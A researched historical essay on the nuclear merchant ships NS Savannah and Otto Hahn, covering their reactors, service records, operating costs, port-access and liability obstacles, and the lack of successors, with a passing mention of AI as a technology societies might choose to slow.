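# NS Savannah and Otto Hahn: nuclear merchant ships that worked but were abandoned

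## The two ships and what they achieved

NS Savannah and Otto Hahn were nuclear-powered merchant ships, a category that excludes warships and icebreakers. The United States government built Savannah to advertise the peaceful uses of atomic energy and kept it in service from 1962 to 1970. The West German research company GKSS ran Otto Hahn from 1968 to 1979. Each ship sailed hundreds of thousands of miles on nuclear power without a major reactor accident. Neither country built another, and only two other nuclear merchant ships have sailed, the Japanese Mutsu and the Soviet Sevmorput.

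Both ships worked, but they had no successors. One explanation is that they cost too much. Another is that ports, liability law and public fear kept them out. Which explanation is right affects whether the ships can serve as an example in the dispute over whether a society can decline or slow a powerful technology that it is able to build, such as AI.

### How a reactor drives a ship

Both ships had a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in power stations on land. Uranium nuclei in the reactor split and release heat (fission), and rods that absorb neutrons slow or stop the process. Pumps drive water past the hot fuel under high pressure, about 80 atmospheres in Otto Hahn, so that it stays liquid well above its usual boiling point. In Savannah the water reached about 570 degrees Fahrenheit (300 Celsius), according to the journalist Newcott (2023), in *This ship was supposed to usher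 in an age of nuclear-powered travel*. This water then passes through a steam generator, where it heats a second supply of water through the walls of metal tubes and turns it to steam. The two supplies never mix, so the radioactive water stays close to the reactor. The steam spins turbines, which turn the propeller through gears. From the steam generator onwards, Savannah was much like any other steamship of its day.

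Nuclear propulsion is attractive because a few tonnes of uranium last for years. The ship can skip bunkering (taking on fuel oil in port) and needs little room for oil tanks. It can also sustain high speeds more easily. Water resistance climbs steeply with speed, so an oil-fired ship burns far more oil per mile when it goes faster and has to refill sooner. Going faster also shortens the life of nuclear fuel, but it still lasts for years. However, the owner needs heavy shielding, a crew with reactor training, and somewhere to service the machinery.

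### Savannah

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the Savannah in 1955 as part of Atoms for Peace, his programme to show the world civilian uses of nuclear energy, and Congress authorised it the following year. The administration told Congress that the president sought "no return on this vessel except the goodwill of men everywhere", and that the ship would not have to prove itself commercially feasible by carrying only goods. Congress wanted a somewhat more practical ship. Erhard Koehler, the ship's senior technical adviser at the Maritime Administration (MARAD), the federal agency that owns it, quotes the legislative history as describing "a practical merchant vessel of combined passenger and cargo design" (Koehler (2025), in *Lessons Learned N.S. SAVANNAH Decommissioning*).

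Savannah was an odd mixture of passenger ship and freighter. It cost $46.9 million, of which $28.3 million went on the nuclear plant and its fuel. The usual figure for the reactor's heat output is 74 megawatts, though Koehler gives 80. The fullest account of the ship in service comes from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and reviewed the operating contracts in 1970. Its report, *Costs of Operating the Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah*, lists 30 staterooms for 60 passengers, a dining room, a veranda, a swimming pool and seven holds for 8,498 tons of freight. Many competing freighters could carry several times as much, and Savannah's streamlined hull made the forward holds slow to load.

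The designers put much of their effort into containing an accident. A steel vessel 50 feet long, with walls up to four inches thick, enclosed the reactor and its steam generators and could hold the pressure if a main coolant pipe burst. Layers of steel and redwood along the sides would absorb the impact of a collision. If the ship sank in deep water, openings in the bottom of the steel vessel would let seawater in so the outside pressure would not crush it.

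Savannah's reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 21 December 1961, and the ship began its maiden voyage in August 1962. On that voyage a faulty instrument shut the reactor down, which the press misreported as a major accident. GAO counts March 1962 to August 1965 as the demonstration phase, in which the ship sailed about 90,000 miles and called at 55 American and foreign ports. In those years it mainly received visitors. By the time passenger service ended in 1965, it had carried 848 passengers and about 4,800 short tons of cargo, little more than half of what it could hold at one time.

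A pay dispute caused the Savannah's longest interruption. In early 1963, while the ship was in Galveston, Texas, for repairs and checks, its nuclear-trained engineering officers objected to how their pay compared with that of the deck officers. They shut down the reactor and went on strike. MARAD cancelled its contract with the operator, States Marine Lines, and chose American Export Isbrandtsen Lines instead. Its new crew needed reactor training, and the ship lost almost a year. *NS Savannah Operating Experience*, a paper by MacMillen, MacMillan and colleagues for the American society of naval architects, kept to the engineering results of the first year but conceded that labour difficulties had had "a significant impact" on operations. The replacement crew was non-union, which left an unresolved dispute over who would staff any later nuclear ships.

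Cargo service began in August 1965. A subsidiary of American Export chartered the ship for one dollar a year, and MARAD covered the losses under the contract. The government was in no position to bargain because, as MARAD later told GAO, no other operator had shown substantial interest. Over the next three years Savannah made 19 voyages and sailed about 240,000 miles within the line's regular schedule: ten trips to the Mediterranean, seven to northern Europe and two to the Far East. The passenger rooms stayed shut because opening them would have cost more than the fares would have brought in. GAO gives the crew as 67, compared with 46 to 55 on similar oil-fired ships. Of the 67, 27 needed at least some nuclear training. Some reference works give a crew of 124, but that figure does not fit the cargo years.

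Savannah refuelled once, between August and October 1968, after about six years. Based on GAO's mileage figures, it had covered about 330,000 miles on its original fuel by then. Technicians replaced only four of the 32 fuel assemblies and moved the others around to even out the wear.

Accounts differ on when Savannah's service ended, and many give 1971 or January 1972. Koehler dates the final reactor shutdown to 8 November 1970 and the removal of the last fuel to 29 September 1971. His dates come from the agency that holds the reactor licence, and the later ones probably refer to the defuelling and lay-up that followed the last voyage. The government ended the service to save its running costs. By then Savannah had sailed roughly 450,000 nautical miles, visited 45 foreign and 32 American ports, and received about 1.5 million visitors.

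### Otto Hahn

GKSS stood for a German name that means, roughly, "company for the use of nuclear energy in shipbuilding and shipping". The company named its ship after the chemist who discovered nuclear fission. Otto Hahn cost 56 million marks. The Howaldtswerke yard in Kiel launched it in 1964, and the reactor started up four years later. The ship was both an ore carrier and a research station, with two laboratories, a conference room, and berths for about 35 scientific staff in addition to a crew of 63.

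Otto Hahn's 38-megawatt reactor had about half the output of Savannah's, and the ship was slower, at 16 or 17 knots against 21. Savannah's steam generators stood beside the reactor and drew hot water from it through pipes. Otto Hahn's engineers put the entire primary water circuit, including the pumps and steam generator, into a single unit made up of the reactor vessel and the shield tank around it, according to *Zerlegung des Reaktordruckbehälters des NS Otto Hahn und Betrachtung von Alternativen* (2015), a study by the German consultancy intac of how to dismantle that unit. This design eliminated the large external coolant pipes whose rupture Savannah's containment had to withstand.

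The European Nuclear Society dates Otto Hahn's first nuclear voyage to 11 October 1968, which agrees with the reactor's start-up that year, though some accounts put the ship's commissioning in October 1969. In 1970 the ship loaded phosphate at Safi in Morocco. It refuelled in 1972, after travelling about 250,000 nautical miles on 1.7 tonnes of uranium. By the end of 1978, according to the Society, it had covered 642,000 nautical miles, well beyond Savannah's distance, and carried 776,000 tonnes of freight. That is about 55 full loads in ten years, which is modest for an ore carrier, but the ship was also used for experiments.

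GKSS shut the reactor down in 1979, by which time access to ports had become a serious obstacle.

### What became of them

After contractors removed Otto Hahn's nuclear plant and a yard fitted diesel engines, the ship returned to sea in 1983 as a container carrier called Trophy. It passed through several owners and names before a scrapyard in Bangladesh broke it up in 2009. The ship spent about ten years under nuclear power and about twenty-five under diesel. The reactor vessel and its shield tank, which together weigh some 480 tonnes, went to the GKSS site at Geesthacht, near Hamburg, in 1981. The plan was to store them in a concrete shaft for five or six years and test the materials. intac found that by 2015 nobody had carried out the tests and the vessel was still in the shaft.

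Savannah still exists. It was a museum ship in South Carolina from 1981 to 1994, then lay in a government reserve fleet in Virginia, and has been in Baltimore since 2008. In 2017 and 2018 Congress funded the dismantling of its nuclear plant. *Nuclear Ship Savannah*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, records that a floating crane lifted out the reactor vessel on 8 November 2022 and that the vessel then went by rail to a disposal site in Utah. Dismantling finished in November 2024, and in January 2025 the NRC approved MARAD's plan for ending the licence.

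The last step has taken longer than MARAD hoped. Koehler and Jennings (2024), in *N.S. Savannah*, thought late 2025 or early 2026 was a reasonable estimate for the end of the licence. But in March 2026 the NRC's project manager told MARAD that the agency still needed more information about the first of five planned reports on the final radiation surveys (Hood (2026), in *NS Savannah Request for Additional Information*). Later press reports give different dates for the end of the licence. NBC Palm Springs' *Atomic Age Meets Baltimore Fleet Week* (2026) put it in 2027, while Kantor (2026), in *The World's First Nuclear-Powered Civilian Ship Is In Danger Of Being Scrapped*, expected it at the close of 2026. Since so many survey reports were still outstanding in the spring, 2027 looks the safer guess. The legal deadline is 2031.

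After that, MARAD may give the ship away, scrap it or sink it as an artificial reef. Savannah is a National Historic Landmark, and a March 2023 agreement requires the agency to make a good-faith effort to preserve it, according to MARAD's *N.S. Savannah Decommissioning and Disposition*. Several groups offered to take the ship, including one that wanted to make it a floating museum in Savannah, Georgia. That plan fell through at the last minute, Kantor reported in October 2026, and the ship will be scrapped unless someone else takes it.

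### In what sense the ships worked

The nuclear propulsion worked for years on both ships. A civilian-designed reactor could drive a merchant ship across oceans on a schedule, with merchant officers at the controls. By mid-1969 the Savannah programme had trained 88 officers and engineers who later obtained reactor operators' licences.

Savannah's reliability is harder to judge. Newcott writes that the ship "operated nearly flawlessly", and its 19 commercial voyages are consistent with that. But most of the praise comes from people close to the ship, and GAO, which examined contracts and costs, expressly did not review the effectiveness of the commercial trial. According to Koehler, in just under nine years, from first start-up to final shutdown, the reactor produced as much energy as it would have in 2.4 years at full power. Port calls, crowds of visitors and the 1963 strike account for much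 of the difference. The figure shows that the reactor ran when its operators wanted it to, but that they often had no reason to run it hard.

The safety record was good, with two blemishes, neither of them the kind of accident a port authority would fear. In its first year Savannah released more than 115,000 US gallons (about 440,000 litres) of very low-level radioactive waste into the sea. Its tanks held only 10,000 gallons, so the designers had badly underestimated how much waste the plant would produce. A special barge, the Atomic Servant, was available to take waste off the ship. On Otto Hahn, some fuel elements were damaged while the reactor was running, so intac expected to find alpha-emitting contamination inside the old reactor vessel.

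Savannah's revenue covered its voyage expenses, but it fell short of the ship's operating costs once port charges and cargo handling were included. This shortfall occurred in all three years that GAO tabulated, even without counting the cost of the special nuclear support on shore. Otto Hahn carried ore, but it was primarily a research project. Koehler and Jennings write that Savannah left service after successfully completing its goals, which is fair for most of them. The ship made nuclear port calls routine in many places, supplied operating data and produced a pool of trained people. But when MARAD began the cargo phase in 1965, it also meant to convince the shipping industry that it could run a nuclear ship successfully in commercial conditions, and no American shipping company went on to build one.

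## The case that they were dropped because they cost too much

Shipping companies had a clear commercial reason not to follow Savannah's example. GAO calculated that in Savannah's first three years of cargo service, the ship cost MARAD an average of $2.9 million a year more than it earned. The government also paid an operating subsidy for ordinary American ships, which covered the extra cost of running an American-flag ship rather than a foreign one, mainly in wages, repairs and insurance. Savannah's net cost was about $2 million a year more than the average subsidy for comparable oil-fired ships on the same trade route, or roughly three times as much.

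### Where the money went

About $1.9 million of the extra $2 million went on training and support ashore. Each year MARAD spent about $300,000 on nuclear training for the crew, $409,000 on a specialist shore staff, and $1,162,000 on a servicing facility at Galveston, which Todd Shipyards ran for this one ship. The facility had heavy cranes, a water-filled pit for spent fuel and a mock-up of the reactor vessel, and Todd set aside 25 acres next to it as a safety zone. MARAD kept paying for the facility even though Savannah did not visit Galveston for two years between its 1966 inspection and its 1968 refuelling.

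Without these costs, Savannah would have needed a subsidy of about $1 million a year, close to that for an ordinary ship, despite its larger crew and higher bills for supplies and maintenance.

Some of the shore spending went on gaining access to ports. The shore staff surveyed harbours and arranged visits, lawyers helped negotiate with foreign governments, and the same budget paid for security and standby tugs. The cost and port-access explanations therefore overlap a little.

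GAO's figures also leave out nuclear fuel, depreciation and MARAD's own administration, so they understate what Savannah cost. Leaving out fuel skews the comparison with oil-fired ships, which had to buy oil out of their earnings. The nuclear plant and its fuel cost $28.3 million. Spread over 25 years, roughly the age at which American merchant ships were then scrapped, that adds $1.1 million a year, less whatever oil-fired machinery would have cost. The true excess may have been closer to $3 million than to $2 million. The next operating period was worse. It lasted only about ten months and cost $3.8 million, including the refuelling, though a 113-day dockers' strike also cut into the ship's work.

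### The decision to lay up Savannah

President Nixon's budget for the 1971 fiscal year proposed laying up the Savannah, and GAO gave Congress its figures to help with the decision. Crook and Patterson (1971), in *Technical, Operational and Economic Report on the N.S. Savannah*, report that the ship's last cargo period ended on 25 July 1970, after six voyages in just over a year.

The official explanation, in the Maritime Administration (MARAD) annual report *Year of Breakthrough* (1971), was that Savannah had "successfully completed the missions for which it was designed". It did not mention money, but the rest of the report points to a financial motive. A law passed in October 1970 was meant to rebuild the American merchant fleet with less federal money per ship. The construction subsidy was to fall from 45 percent of a ship's price to 35 percent by 1976, and Nixon challenged shipowners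 to depend less on subsidies in general. MARAD was also closing old programmes that it considered marginal, and an experimental ship that cost three times the usual operating subsidy was an obvious candidate.

*Historic survey on nuclear merchant ships* (Freire and de Andrade, 2015) also lists poor economics among the reasons Savannah was withdrawn, along with unreliable components and the officers' pay dispute. It puts total spending on the ship at $90 million and its earnings at $12 million over five years.

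MARAD still sponsored work that year on a standard reactor for merchant ships. The work indicated that nuclear power could beat oil-fired steam turbines on cost above about 100,000 shaft horsepower (the power that reaches the propeller shaft). By that estimate Savannah, with about 20,000, had been far too small for a reactor to pay.

### Would a fleet have been cheaper?

Training, shore staff and the Galveston facility were single-ship costs, which one nuclear ship had to bear alone and a fleet could have shared. Todd's manager and MARAD officials told GAO that Galveston could easily service ten nuclear ships, assuming that each needed new fuel every two and a half years. Dividing the bills by ten gives a rough idea of how much difference a fleet would have made:

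| What ten ships share | Single-ship costs charged to each ship per year | Excess over an ordinary ship's subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Savannah as it was) | $1.87 million | $2.0 million |
| The servicing facility | $0.83 million | about $0.95 million |
| The facility, shore staff and training | $0.19 million | about $0.3 million |

Sharing the facility alone would have halved the excess. The bottom row is an upper bound on what sharing could save. No real fleet would have reached it, because every additional ship would have needed its own nuclear-trained crew, which would have added to training costs. MARAD officials also expected the shore staff to cost somewhat more in total if it managed more ships. Even the middle row overstates the likely saving, because ten ships on that fuel cycle would have needed four refuellings a year. Galveston's costs rose by more than half between the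 second and third years of cargo service, when its staff were preparing for just one refuelling.

Still, the lack of sister ships weakens the claim that nuclear ships were simply too expensive. It was part of the reason Savannah cost so much, and that cost was part of the reason companies declined to order more. A government could have ended this cycle by paying for a fleet, but nine more ships at Savannah's price would have cost about $420 million. That is more than MARAD's subsidised shipbuilding contracts for all of fiscal 1971, a record year, which came to nearly $400 million.

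Savannah's small holds and empty cabins also made it a poor model for a working freighter. Robert Bosnak, who had led the marine inspectors responsible for the ship, thought its designers had ensured it would have a short life by combining passengers and cargo. A nuclear ship built only for freight would have earned more, so Savannah's losses were larger than those a reactor alone would have caused.

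### What dearer oil would have changed

Savannah left service about three years before oil became expensive, and some supporters believe it retired too soon. In Atomic Insights' *Why Did The NS Savannah Fail?* (1995), the nuclear advocate Rod Adams estimated that an oil-fired ship of Savannah's power would have burned about 120 tons of fuel a day, and that the price of this fuel rose from about $20 a ton in 1972 to $80 in early 1974. For a ship at sea 330 days a year, the extra $60 a ton comes to about $2.4 million a year, more than the $2 million gap.

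Adams was right to count only the rise in the price of oil, because the original comparison already includes what Savannah saved at the old price. But he was wrong to assume 330 days under way a year. That figure suits a tanker much better than a general cargo ship of the period, which spent much of the year in port while dockers moved the freight piece by piece. In cargo service Savannah averaged about 80,000 miles a year. At 20 knots a ship covers 480 miles a day, so Savannah was under way for only about 167 days a year. An oil-fired ship on the same schedule would have burned about 20,000 tons a year, and the price rise would have added $1.2 million to its fuel bill. Savannah would still have been some $800,000 a year more expensive.

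To compete, nuclear ships needed cheaper reactors as well as expensive oil and a fleet to share servicing facilities. With ten ships using Galveston, Savannah's excess cost falls to about $0.95 million, less than the $1.2 million saved on oil at the higher price. But this comparison leaves out the cost of the reactor and its fuel. Including the $1.1 million a year for Savannah's nuclear plant probably makes the ship more expensive than its oil-fired equivalent again.

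### The ship that Krupp never ordered

West Germany faced the same question before Otto Hahn had carried any cargo. GKSS wanted a second nuclear ship, a purely commercial one, and thought it had found a customer in the steel and engineering group Krupp. Krupp's shipping company had announced that it was considering a 205,000-ton nuclear ore carrier. Krupp's Bremen shipyard, A.G. "Weser", could build the hull, and the electrical company AEG was eager to supply the reactor.

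Neumann's *Das Unternehmen Krupp in der Schiffsreaktorenentwicklung 1955–1980* gives a different account, based on Krupp's archive. In July 1968 AEG asked how serious the plan was. Krupp answered that it was interested in working together, that it was not proposing an economic comparison with conventional ships, and that federal money was available. The minutes of a Krupp board meeting on 12 August recorded that management had not requested such a ship and the board had not approved one. The preliminary work was meant to obtain public funds. Apparently nobody told AEG or GKSS. AEG was still sending offers a year later, and in February 1969 GKSS informed the research minister that it had won Krupp over. The minister was willing in principle to support a second ship, but wanted the problem of port access solved first.

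Participants at a GKSS meeting in March 1970 discussed the ore carrier, which would cost 132 million marks to build with a reactor and 82 million without one. Higher operating costs added 19 million, so taxpayers would have to cover an extra 69 million marks. The participants hoped to cut this to 44 million by saving on crew, construction, insurance and fuel.

The 19 million marks is hard to interpret because the minutes give no period for it. Neumann infers from later project papers that it was probably a yearly figure. If so, the subsidy would have grown by that amount with each further year in service, and 69 million marks badly understates it. But 19 million marks was then about $5 million, well over twice Savannah's yearly excess, so the figure may cover several years. The effect on the building cost is clearer, with the reactor raising the price of the ship by about 60 percent.

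AEG and the shipyard both withdrew their offers, and GKSS stopped pursuing the ore carrier during 1970. Krupp may have been an unusually reluctant customer, since it had needed a federal guarantee in 1967 to get through a financial crisis. But Neumann found the same reluctance elsewhere in German industry. Companies accepted federal grants for studies, but none tried to build a nuclear ship with its own money. By 1964, the federal government had spent about 8.5 million marks on studies by shipyards and reactor builders, and still had no design that was ready to build.

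Heinrich-Günter Schafstall, a manager at Krupp, thought the designers should have designed a ship around the reactor instead of taking a conventional ship and replacing its engine. He proposed a nuclear pusher vessel that would couple to floating cargo units outside the harbour, which would have kept the reactor out of ordinary ports. A 1971 Krupp paper estimated that such designs could cut transport costs by up to 20 percent compared with earlier nuclear ship designs. GKSS never seriously pursued the idea, and Neumann holds it partly responsible for the lack of a second ship.

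### Bigger ships after the 1973 oil crisis

In October 1973 the price of crude oil jumped by 70 percent, to more than five dollars a barrel, and kept rising in 1974. In March 1974 the German committee on nuclear ships heard that the research ministry was receiving many enquiries. A board member of the shipping line Hapag-Lloyd told the committee that his main worry was whether ships could get fuel at all. The members concluded that even a demonstration ship might now cover its costs.

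They had in mind NCS 80, a container ship of 80,000 shaft horsepower that GKSS had been developing with the reactor builder Interatom. Container ships suited nuclear power better than Savannah had, because they were fast and spent less time in port. Jager, Lettnin and colleagues (1976) reported in *Nuclear Ships* that NCS 80 was by then going through the licensing procedure. One of the co-authors was Schafstall, who had moved to GKSS by that time or did so soon afterwards.

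After years of difficult negotiation, NCS 80 became the only German design of the period that the reactor safety commission accepted as licensable in principle. By then, Neumann writes, the economic outlook was so poor, despite the oil crisis, that even GKSS no longer considered building it. One likely reason is that sailing more slowly was a cheaper way for owners to cope with high oil prices than installing a reactor. Slower ships need much less power, and reactors were most competitive at high power. *Nuclear merchant ships* (1978), a German economic comparison, also predicted that such ships would remain improbable for a long time, but cited environmental objections as an important reason.

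The shipyards stayed interested for about as long as the grants lasted. In 1973 A.G. "Weser" agreed to pay 20 percent of the cost of its share in a study of a larger nuclear container ship, because it wanted the know-how. In March 1976, when the government asked companies to cover half the cost of future research, the yard's board decided to stall.

American plans followed a similar course on a larger scale. In April 1974, the Maritime Transportation Research Board's *Nuclear Merchant Ships* recommended a strategy for developing an American nuclear merchant fleet. Newport News Shipbuilding, the country's largest shipyard and an experienced builder of nuclear warships, then designed a 600,000-ton tanker for MARAD in its study *Nuclear powered tanker*. In February 1977, the yard signed a letter of intent with the tanker owner Ravi Tikkoo for up to three of them. According to MarineLink's *Newport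 News Signs Letter Of Intent To Build 600,000-DWT Nuclear-Propelled Tankers* (1977), each would cost $325 million before inflation and have 110,000 shaft horsepower, just above the level at which MARAD thought nuclear power would pay.

Adams's argument works much better for a ship like this. At the rate of fuel consumption he assumed for Savannah, an oil-fired tanker of 110,000 horsepower would burn about 660 tons a day. At $80 a ton, its fuel would cost more than $17 million over a 330-day year. But under the letter of intent, a contract depended on regulators, insurance, nuclear indemnity, financing and a new law reserving part of American seaborne trade for American ships. Even with such large fuel savings, the partners wanted protection from foreign competition. Newport News never built the tankers.

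Nuclear ships still cost much more to build. In August 2026 the British company Core Power signed an agreement with MARAD and proposed a fleet of 50 American nuclear merchant ships, at $700 million each. The Maritime Executive's *US Plan Advances for 50-Ship Nuclear-Powered Merchant Fleet* puts the equivalent conventional ship at $250 million. Core Power argues that its ships would be faster and spend more time at sea, so a conventional fleet would need 66 percent more tonnage to carry the same goods. On that estimate, $415 million of conventional shipping does the work of one $700 million nuclear ship, and fuel savings have to make up the difference. No one has ordered the fleet. World Nuclear News' *Core Power teams up with US Administration on maritime nuclear* describes the agreement as a non-exclusive memorandum of cooperation. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Takes Next Step Toward Nuclear-Powered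 Commercial Ships*, lists insurance and financing among the obstacles it is meant to address.

### Why navies and icebreakers kept their reactors

Navies and icebreaker operators kept using nuclear propulsion throughout this period. Freire and de Andrade count about 700 naval reactors worldwide over the years. The Soviet Union launched its nuclear icebreaker Lenin in the late 1950s and later built more, and the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Developments on the Water* calls polar icebreaking "a very sensible application" of nuclear energy. An icebreaker works at high power for weeks, far from any fuel supply. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months because its reactor needs no air. These ships need that endurance, whereas a freighter on a regular route can take on oil at the next port.

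Navies also had enough nuclear ships to spread the support costs that Savannah bore alone. One American barge serviced the reactors of the Navy's nuclear carriers and cruisers for more than 50 years, according to NAVSEA's *Decommissioning work on historic nuclear support facility, SSSB, draws to a close* (2023).

The comparison does not isolate the effect of cost, because a navy does not have to buy commercial insurance or satisfy private lenders. Comparing ships within the US Navy is a better test. According to GAO's *Nuclear or Conventional Power for Surface Combatant Ships?* (1977), most military experts by the 1970s agreed that submarines and large aircraft carriers should be nuclear, but they disagreed about the cruisers, frigates and destroyers that escorted the carriers. Nuclear escorts were more capable, but analysts could not put a value on many of the benefits. The Defense Department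 estimated that if it bought only nuclear escorts, the same money would pay for 25 to 35 fewer ships. Carriers and escorts sailed together, and the same government would have been responsible for an accident on either, so the dispute was about whether the extra endurance was worth the price.

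## The case that ports, liability and public fear kept them out

Warships and icebreakers had another advantage over merchant ships because they could operate without visiting foreign ports. A navy has its own bases, and the Soviet icebreakers worked along the Soviet coast. A freighter has to enter other countries' ports to earn money, and any country may turn a nuclear ship away. Before one arrived, the host government usually wanted to know how safe the reactor was and who would pay if it contaminated the harbour.

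The worry about payment was reasonable. A country that licenses a power station on its own soil will suffer the consequences of an accident there and can put the station far from its cities, whereas a nuclear ship sails into other countries' port cities. The legal scholar Handrlica (2019) points out in *The Rijeka Draft of a Convention on the Liability of Operators* that the ship's home government would feel less pressure to compensate victims in a distant harbour.

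### How a nuclear ship gained entry

Permission to enter a port usually took the form of an agreement between the ship's home government and the government of the port. Talks could begin years before a visit. According to Neumann, Bremen and Hamburg were asked in autumn 1958, before Savannah's launch, to explain what legal conditions a nuclear ship would face there. Savannah visited Hamburg and Bremerhaven in the summer of 1964. In the United States, the operating company's lawyers worked out the arrangements with MARAD, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors at the time.

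The port government also needed evidence about the reactor. Since 1960 the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), has had a chapter on nuclear ships. It requires a safety assessment that covers hazards to the crew, the public, waterways, and food and water supplies. The home government must approve the assessment and make it available to the countries the ship is due to visit, early enough for them to judge it themselves. When the ship arrives, inspectors may check that it has a valid nuclear safety certificate and poses no unreasonable radiation hazard.

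Governments signed agreements that settled who would pay after an accident, up to what limit, and which courts would hear the claims. West Germany's agreement with the Netherlands, signed in October 1968, limited liability for Otto Hahn to 400 million marks and sent all claims to a court in The Hague. That limit was then worth $100 million, about seven times what the ship had cost to build. An agreement with Liberia in 1970 set the same limit but let victims choose between German and Liberian courts.

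France had to change its liability law before it could sign an agreement. Savannah was due at Le Havre in January 1966, and Chevalier (1965), in *Responsabilité civile des exploitants de navires nucléaires*, urged the French Senate to pass a liability bill in time. Under ordinary French law, victims would have had a harder time getting compensation, and the owner of a conventional ship that carelessly rammed Savannah might have faced ruinous claims. The bill made the nuclear ship's operator solely liable, up to 500 million francs (about $100 million), a fifth of what the United States was offering. It also allowed France to turn away any nuclear ship that came without an equivalent guarantee. Parliament worked in some haste, and when a deputy asked when an operator "takes charge" of nuclear fuel, the minister referred the deputy to the Larousse dictionary.

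Some governments asked for much less. Handrlica notes that around 1970 Otto Hahn entered ports in Morocco, Iran, Mauritania, Senegal and Togo without any treaty. All of these countries except Iran exported phosphate or iron ore, so they had a reason to welcome an ore carrier.

### The liability convention that never took effect

In 1959 a working group of the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that there would be about 300 nuclear ships by 1970. Maritime lawyers hoped to settle liability for such ships with one set of rules for all countries, and that September an international committee of them drafted a treaty in Rijeka. After two rounds of talks in Brussels, a diplomatic conference adopted the *Convention on the Liability of Operators of Nuclear Vessels* (1962).

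The convention makes the operator absolutely liable, so victims must prove that a nuclear incident on the ship caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. With narrow exceptions, nobody else is liable, including the company that built the reactor. Victims therefore have a single party to sue, and owners of ordinary ships do not need insurance against a collision with a nuclear one. In return, the operator's liability is capped at 1,500 million gold francs per incident, then worth about 88 tonnes of pure gold, or $100 million at the official price. The operator must carry insurance, and the state that licensed the ship pays whatever the insurance does not cover, up to the limit. Victims can sue either in that state or in the country where they suffered the damage, normally within ten years.

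The treaty needed ratification by one state that licensed a nuclear ship and one other state. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries then operating nuclear ships, disliked it because it also covered warships, so foreign courts might rule on their navies. Chevalier told the French Senate that both countries had abstained in the vote on the treaty, but Handrlica counts them among the ten that voted against it. Handrlica is probably right. Of the 50 delegations, 28 voted in favour, ten voted against and eight were absent. That leaves four abstentions, which Handrlica attributes to the Scandinavian countries.

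That left West Germany, which signed in October 1974. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships* shows no German ratification. It lists Portugal, the Netherlands and Lebanon as having ratified, and Madagascar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria as having joined later. Since Portugal had ratified in 1968, German ratification alone could have brought the convention into force while Otto Hahn was still sailing.

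This probably would not have opened many ports. The convention expressly lets each country refuse entry to a nuclear ship, even one that meets all its terms. It would have saved governments from negotiating liability from scratch each time, but Germany's agreements with Argentina and Brazil already avoided much of that work by referring to the convention's rules. Handrlica thinks the licensing states did not bother to ratify partly because such agreements were available.

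Governments had no detailed international standard for judging a nuclear ship's safety while Savannah and Otto Hahn ran on nuclear power. SOLAS sets only basic requirements for nuclear ships. In 1981, two years after Otto Hahn's reactor shut down, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted a Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships to supplement them.

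### Otto Hahn's search for ports

The best evidence that access mattered comes from Otto Hahn. Neumann writes that GKSS had to negotiate with each country separately and could often get permission only by offering high liability sums. The permits were always temporary, and governments revoked some. Many countries refused, including some in Europe. In ten years the ship visited 33 ports in 22 countries, mostly in Africa and South America, and called at most of them only once.

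Having to negotiate entry to each new port was a serious handicap for an ore carrier like Otto Hahn. Savannah ran on a shipping line's regular routes, so its operator could arrange entry to a limited set of ports and use them repeatedly. A bulk carrier usually goes wherever the next cargo is, and if each new port requires months of diplomacy, the owner will lose most of those cargoes to other ships.

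Accounts of Otto Hahn also commonly state that it could never use the Suez or Panama canals. The Suez refusal is better documented, but war closed that canal to all ships from 1967 to 1975, so a refusal could only have mattered in Otto Hahn's last few years. Savannah passed through the Panama Canal in 1962, when the United States ran it.

Port access also affected plans for a second German ship. When Otto Hahn entered service in October 1968, the research minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, announced that the government would support another. By 28 March 1969 he was more cautious, writing to GKSS that his ministry was willing in principle, but only if the whole German shipping industry benefited and, above all, the problem of port access was solved first. GKSS replied that companies would start new projects only if they could rely on public support. In May the ministry accepted this in principle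 but kept its condition. It also suggested keeping nuclear ships away from densely populated areas, but GKSS did not take up the idea.

Stoltenberg's condition is good evidence that port access worried the government, but it was not his only concern. In February 1969 he had asked a shipyard about the economic prospects of such a ship, though no reply survives. Krupp's board had never approved buying one, so his condition did not stop a purchase that Krupp was otherwise ready to make.

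Neumann calls Otto Hahn's 1979 shutdown the logical consequence of three problems: GKSS had not secured port access, no international liability law was in force, and no shipowner would order a nuclear ship. This is a historian's judgement, and Neumann quotes no official statement of the reasons. GKSS was also losing interest in nuclear ships by then. It had moved into other fields of research and in 1979 dropped the word for nuclear energy from its name.

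### Why Savannah had less trouble

Savannah's record makes it hard to argue that ports were generally closed to nuclear ships. It visited 45 foreign ports, although Australia, New Zealand and Japan reportedly kept it out. But Savannah had the backing of the leading Western power, whose diplomats could present each visit as a gesture of goodwill and offer a guarantee of $500 million, five times the limit in Germany's agreements. A private shipping company would have had none of these advantages without its government's help.

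Insurance shows how much the ship depended on that help. GAO found that Savannah's operator had no difficulty buying ordinary liability cover. A plan covering about 1,300 ships provided up to $25 million of cover against claims for illness, injury, accidents and damaged cargo. From August 1965 to February 1970, premiums came to about $369,000 and the insurer paid out about $38,000 in claims. MARAD concluded that commercial insurance was readily available for nuclear merchant ships. *Lessons of Savannah* (1966), a report for MARAD by George G. Sharp, the firm that had designed the ship, also foresaw no insurance problems and suggested that all restrictions on nuclear ships might eventually disappear.

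Savannah's insurance policies excluded nuclear accidents, which were covered by a $500 million indemnity from the AEC. The ship's experience therefore showed that insurers would cover a nuclear ship against ordinary mishaps, but not whether they would cover the reactor or at what price. The $100 million limit in the 1962 convention was more than the insurance market could provide, and remained so for at least a decade, according to Handrlica. Any commercial nuclear fleet would have needed government backing for its nuclear liability.

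### Public fear and official caution

Most of the obstacles described so far came from officials, who wanted safety documents and money and often admitted the ship once they had them. Public fear was harder to deal with. It was present in West Germany from the start. In 1957 Erich Bagge, a physicist and co-founder of GKSS, complained that people pictured Hiroshima and Nagasaki whenever anyone mentioned a reactor. But the fear was not universal, since about 1.5 million people chose to board Savannah. It did much more damage to the two later nuclear merchant ships.

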